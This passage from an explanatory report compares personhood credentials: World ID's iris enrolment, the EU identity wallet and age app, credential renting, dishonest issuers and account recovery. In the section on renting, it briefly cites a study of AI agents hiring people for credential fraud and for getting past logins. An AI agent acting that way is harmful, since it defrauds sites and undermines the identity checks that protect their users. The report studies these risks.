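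The limit of one account per person holds only if the site accepts a single issuer. If it accepts five, Ana can enrol with each and open five accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because they want people to have a choice of issuers. Druking would have needed 458 people with five accounts each to supply his 2,290 accounts. Five accounts per person is still a much stricter limit than a phone check sets.

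### World ID

World, which began as the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, enrols people with the Orb, a metal sphere that photographs the face and both irises. Software converts an iris image into a 12,800-bit code, according to *Large-Scale MPC* (2024), a paper on World's matching system. Two pictures of the same eye differ slightly, so the system leaves out faulty bits, counts the remaining bits on which two codes disagree, and treats a small difference as a match. It compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled.

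This becomes harder as the project grows. Suppose the system mistakenly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons. It would wrongly refuse about 1.8 percent of newcomers with 18 million people enrolled, and about 63 percent with a billion enrolled.

If nobody matches, World adds the user's key to a list, and her phone can later prove in zero knowledge that it holds one of the listed keys. World's co-founder Alex Blania described these steps in Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet*. Sites receive a different code for each context, so World ID uses essentially the same mechanism as Ana did.

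Blania also said that World had no database of biometric data, because only a numerical code summarising the image left the Orb. Whether that is true depends on whether the code counts as biometric data, since the system must keep something derived from a person's eyes to recognise her if she returns. World addresses this by splitting each code among several computers, which compare codes jointly without any one of them seeing a whole code. Users still have to trust the operators not to put the pieces together.

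Regulators have objected mostly to how World enrols people. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop in May 2024, judging its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive", according to *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026). Spain and Portugal had halted the scans in March 2024, and Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025. Also in May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there, because it had induced people to consent by giving them its cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy regulator made a similar finding and issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025. Better cryptography would not resolve the objection about consent. Deletion also conflicts with the limit on credentials, since people can enrol again once their iris codes are deleted.

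World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and by 2026 it counted about 18 million verified people. In October 2026 it opened its identity app to more than 150 countries, but users still had to visit an Orb to get proof that they were human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

Platforms have begun to accept the credential. World announced deals with Tinder and Zoom in April 2026, and on 18 October it made the Zoom service available to all of Zoom's business customers. The service compares the Orb's picture of a user with a new selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the user's picture for 24 hours, or for up to 30 days if the employer chooses a longer period. This helps a company that fears deepfakes of its executives, but the service only checks that a face belongs to the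 account and doesn't check whether someone has several accounts.

Torpey points out that some of the first firms to try the service, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. World launched the Zoom service as part of a package for banks but named no bank as a customer.

### The EU wallet and the age app

The EU has a different way to establish that people are unique, since its member states already keep population records. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer at least one digital identity wallet, free to individuals, by 24 December 2026. Each wallet holds identity data that the state has signed.

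Most EU countries will miss the deadline for delivering a digital identity wallet. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three had delivered one by mid-September. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted a Latvian official as saying that practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may explain why he did not count the early wallets.

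Sites can still track a user through the signatures in the wallet. She can show a site one fact, such as her nationality, and hide the rest, but her phone also sends the state's signature, a long number that stays the same each time. Two sites that compare signatures can tell that they have the same visitor, even if neither knows her name.

The state could issue her many copies of the data, each with a different signature, and her phone could use each copy once. The two sites would then find no matching signatures. But the state has seen every signature it issued, so it could identify her if a site sent it one.

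Zero-knowledge proofs would solve both problems, because the phone would prove that it held a valid signature without showing the signature itself. The Commission has published two specifications for such proofs. Porcelli reports that one of the methods works with the signatures that states already use and takes less than a second on a phone. The Commission's model app, on which countries can base their own, still had the proofs switched off in October 2026, but a country could switch them on in its own wallet.

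The wallet doesn't limit accounts either. It must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each site, but the current design lets a user have several pseudonyms at one site, or delete one and get another. A person may also have more than one wallet. Commission planners have discussed a cap as a defence against troll farms, and in September 2026 they still considered one necessary in the long run. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) treats such a cap as a possible secondary goal for the wallet.

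The EU's age-verification app is simpler. A provider checks the user's age and sends her phone a batch of single-use digital statements that she is over the age limit. Unlike sites that query the wallet, sites that accept these statements don't have to register with the authorities. The specification recommends zero-knowledge proofs over single-use statements, because the provider has seen every statement it issued and could help a site trace one to the user. Like other age checks, the app doesn't limit how many accounts a person can have.

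The Commission released an early version of the app in 2025. In April 2026 it issued a non-binding recommendation urging member states to make it available by the end of the year. EFF (2025) criticised the early release as rushed and warned of function creep.

| | World ID | EU wallet | EU age app |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person needs to enrol | An iris scan at an Orb | Identity data from a member state | Proof of age |
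| Can a site limit each person to one account? | Yes | No | No |
| Can two sites match a user through the credential? | No | Yes, if the phone shows the same signed copy twice | No, if each statement is used once |
| Could the issuer help a site trace her? | No, if her phone keeps the secret | Yes, until wallets use zero-knowledge proofs | Yes, unless the app uses zero-knowledge proofs |
| State in late 2026 | About 18 million people verified | Due on 24 December, late in most countries | Recommended for release by the end of the year |

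Porcelli proposes a way to use the wallet before its designers fix these problems. Ana would show her wallet to one registered issuer, which would sign a fixed number of tokens for her browser. The issuer would use a blind signature, a method David Chaum invented in the 1980s, so it would never see what it signed. This is like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Ana's browser would spend one token at each site she visited. The issuer could not recognise the token later, and the site would learn only that a person had vouched for the visit.

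This would work better for reading than for commenting, since the site could not recognise Ana when she returned and so could not ban her. The limit on tokens would also be unreliable for now, because she could get another batch by showing the issuer a new pseudonym.

### Renting and coercion

Idena, a blockchain project that began in 2019, shows that limiting each person to one credential does not necessarily stop someone from controlling many. Idena had its members take a test at the same time, to stop anyone from passing as two people. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, found that many of the accounts belonged to hidden pools. "Puppeteers" controlled most of the pools, and the more successful puppeteers paid real people to pass the test for them. Ohlhaver and colleagues calculated that 23 entities controlled about 40 percent of the accounts by May 2022 and collected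 almost half of the network's rewards. Three of those entities controlled about 19 percent of the accounts.

Idena had only a few thousand members, and it paid them in cryptocurrency, which made renting accounts attractive. A forum that pays nothing would have less renting. But political operators also pay for accounts, and supporters lent theirs to Druking.

Renting a credential would still cost more than buying a phone code. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hired people for jobs that included credential fraud and getting past logins, at a median price of $25. If renting a credential cost that much, 10,000 accounts on one forum would cost $250,000, compared with $1,000 for accounts verified with British phone numbers. But the same 10,000 people could also open accounts on 49 other sites, and if they charged nothing extra, each account would cost 50 cents.

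Issuers can make it harder to rent out a credential by checking that its owner is still the one using it. World's Face Auth compares a selfie with the picture taken by the Orb, and that picture stays on the user's phone. Someone who buys the phone will fail the check. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design that would instead run a face check in a sealed section of a cloud server. The server would see the user's face, so users would have to trust more than just their own phones. Neither check stops an owner from taking the selfie and then handing over the account.

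Other deterrents are cryptographic. One design reveals a credential's owner if anyone uses it too often in one place. Another lets a buyer steal the seller's secret, so a seller who rents it out risks losing it. Porcelli notes that neither is part of an existing standard. Both designs would also punish a victim whose husband or employer forced her to hand over her credential, even though she had no choice and could not be deterred.

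Privacy makes this kind of abuse harder to detect. An issuer that can't see where people use their credentials won't notice that 300 of them have joined the same forum on the same afternoon, so the forum would have to. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that systems such as World ID guarantee a limit per person only to the extent that people cannot resell their credentials, share them, or have software generate them.

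Some users seem willing to accept repeated checks. *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation* (2025) reports interviews with 23 people in the United States and Europe about how such a system should work. Their suggestions included regular biometric checks, credentials that expire, and government supervision of issuers. The sample was small, and 65 percent of the participants had a background in technology, so people who find phones difficult to use may feel differently.

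### False people and missing people

A dishonest issuer can add fingerprints that belong to nobody to its list. Sites could not tell these fake users from real ones, because the credential hides the details that would expose them. A government that issues credentials could create 50,000 fake supporters on a forum in an afternoon.

Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. A public list also lets anyone count the credentials, so a country with 5 million adults could not issue 7 million without attracting attention. It could probably hide an extra 50,000, or 1 percent of its adult population. Sites could stop accepting credentials from an issuer caught cheating, but its honest users would lose access too.

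An issuer can also refuse real people. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, so credentials based on government ID would leave them out. World doesn't require documents, but applicants have to get to an Orb. A hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents or, as Porcelli notes, revoke a critic's identity data and prevent her from getting more tokens.

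Having several issuers helps here, since a refugee whom a state rejects might enrol with a charity. Some issuers might need neither documents nor biometrics. At "pseudonym parties", for example, people who want a credential gather in different places at the same hour, and each person gets one on the way out. Nobody can attend two parties at once, so organisers can limit each person to one credential without knowing who anyone is. A nurse on shift or a man who can't leave his bed may be unable to attend.

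Adler and colleagues also suggest that sites keep their basic services open to people without credentials. That would reduce the harm, but readers may start to assume that anyone without a badge is a bot.

### Losing the phone

If Ana loses her phone, she also loses the secret stored on it. The office can enrol her again with a new secret, but her codes will be different, so the forum and the support group will treat her as a new user and she may lose both accounts. A banned troll could also report his phone lost and return to the forum with a clean record.

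The office could prevent both problems by keeping a copy of everyone's secret, but it could then trace everyone. Ana could instead keep her own encrypted backup, which protects her privacy as long as she doesn't lose the backup too. This doesn't stop the troll, who can claim to have lost his backup. If the office made people wait a year between replacements, he would get one new account a year on each site, which most forums could tolerate.

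Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that the EU wallet could make account recovery easier across the web. If a new wallet could produce the same pseudonym as the lost one, Ana could get back into her accounts without asking each site's support staff for help. The pseudonym would have to depend on something that isn't lost with the phone, and the designers would have to prevent the state from accessing it.

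### Who controls the issuer

Adler and colleagues warn that credentials could concentrate power in issuers and the largest platforms. If most sites accepted only World ID, a private company could decide who took part in public discussion and on what terms. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (2023) observes that World had set aside 25 percent of its tokens for its core team and investors, which gave a small group great influence over a project that promised decentralised control. A state that ran the only issuer would have similar power, and it would also have police and courts.

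Competition between issuers is the usual answer, but each additional issuer that a site accepts lets every user, including people who help bot operators, open another account. A small forum may also prefer to deal with only one issuer. Independent audits and published software help even with a single issuer, though most users would have to take an expert's word for the findings.

### Sites that ask for names anyway

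A site that could ask only for proof of personhood may still prefer a name, because names are useful for advertising, debt collection and answering police requests. Adler and colleagues add that a dishonest site might trick users into uploading their IDs by falsely claiming that their credentials need renewal.

Under the 2024 European regulation, sites that use the wallet may not refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires them to identify the user. If a government required names on social media, as some European politicians want, this rule would no longer protect social media users in that country. From 24 December 2026, a site must also register before it may query a wallet, and the Commission's model app checks the registration.

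Registration doesn't show Ana whether a request is reasonable, and she may be in a hurry and approve whatever appears on the screen. *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) describes an assistant that shows users what experts recommend, what other users think, or both. The study tested it on 1,024 people who had to decide whether to give various websites the credentials they asked for. An assistant may keep Ana from giving a wine shop her address, but if the shop won't sell to her without it, she still has to disclose it or go without the wine.
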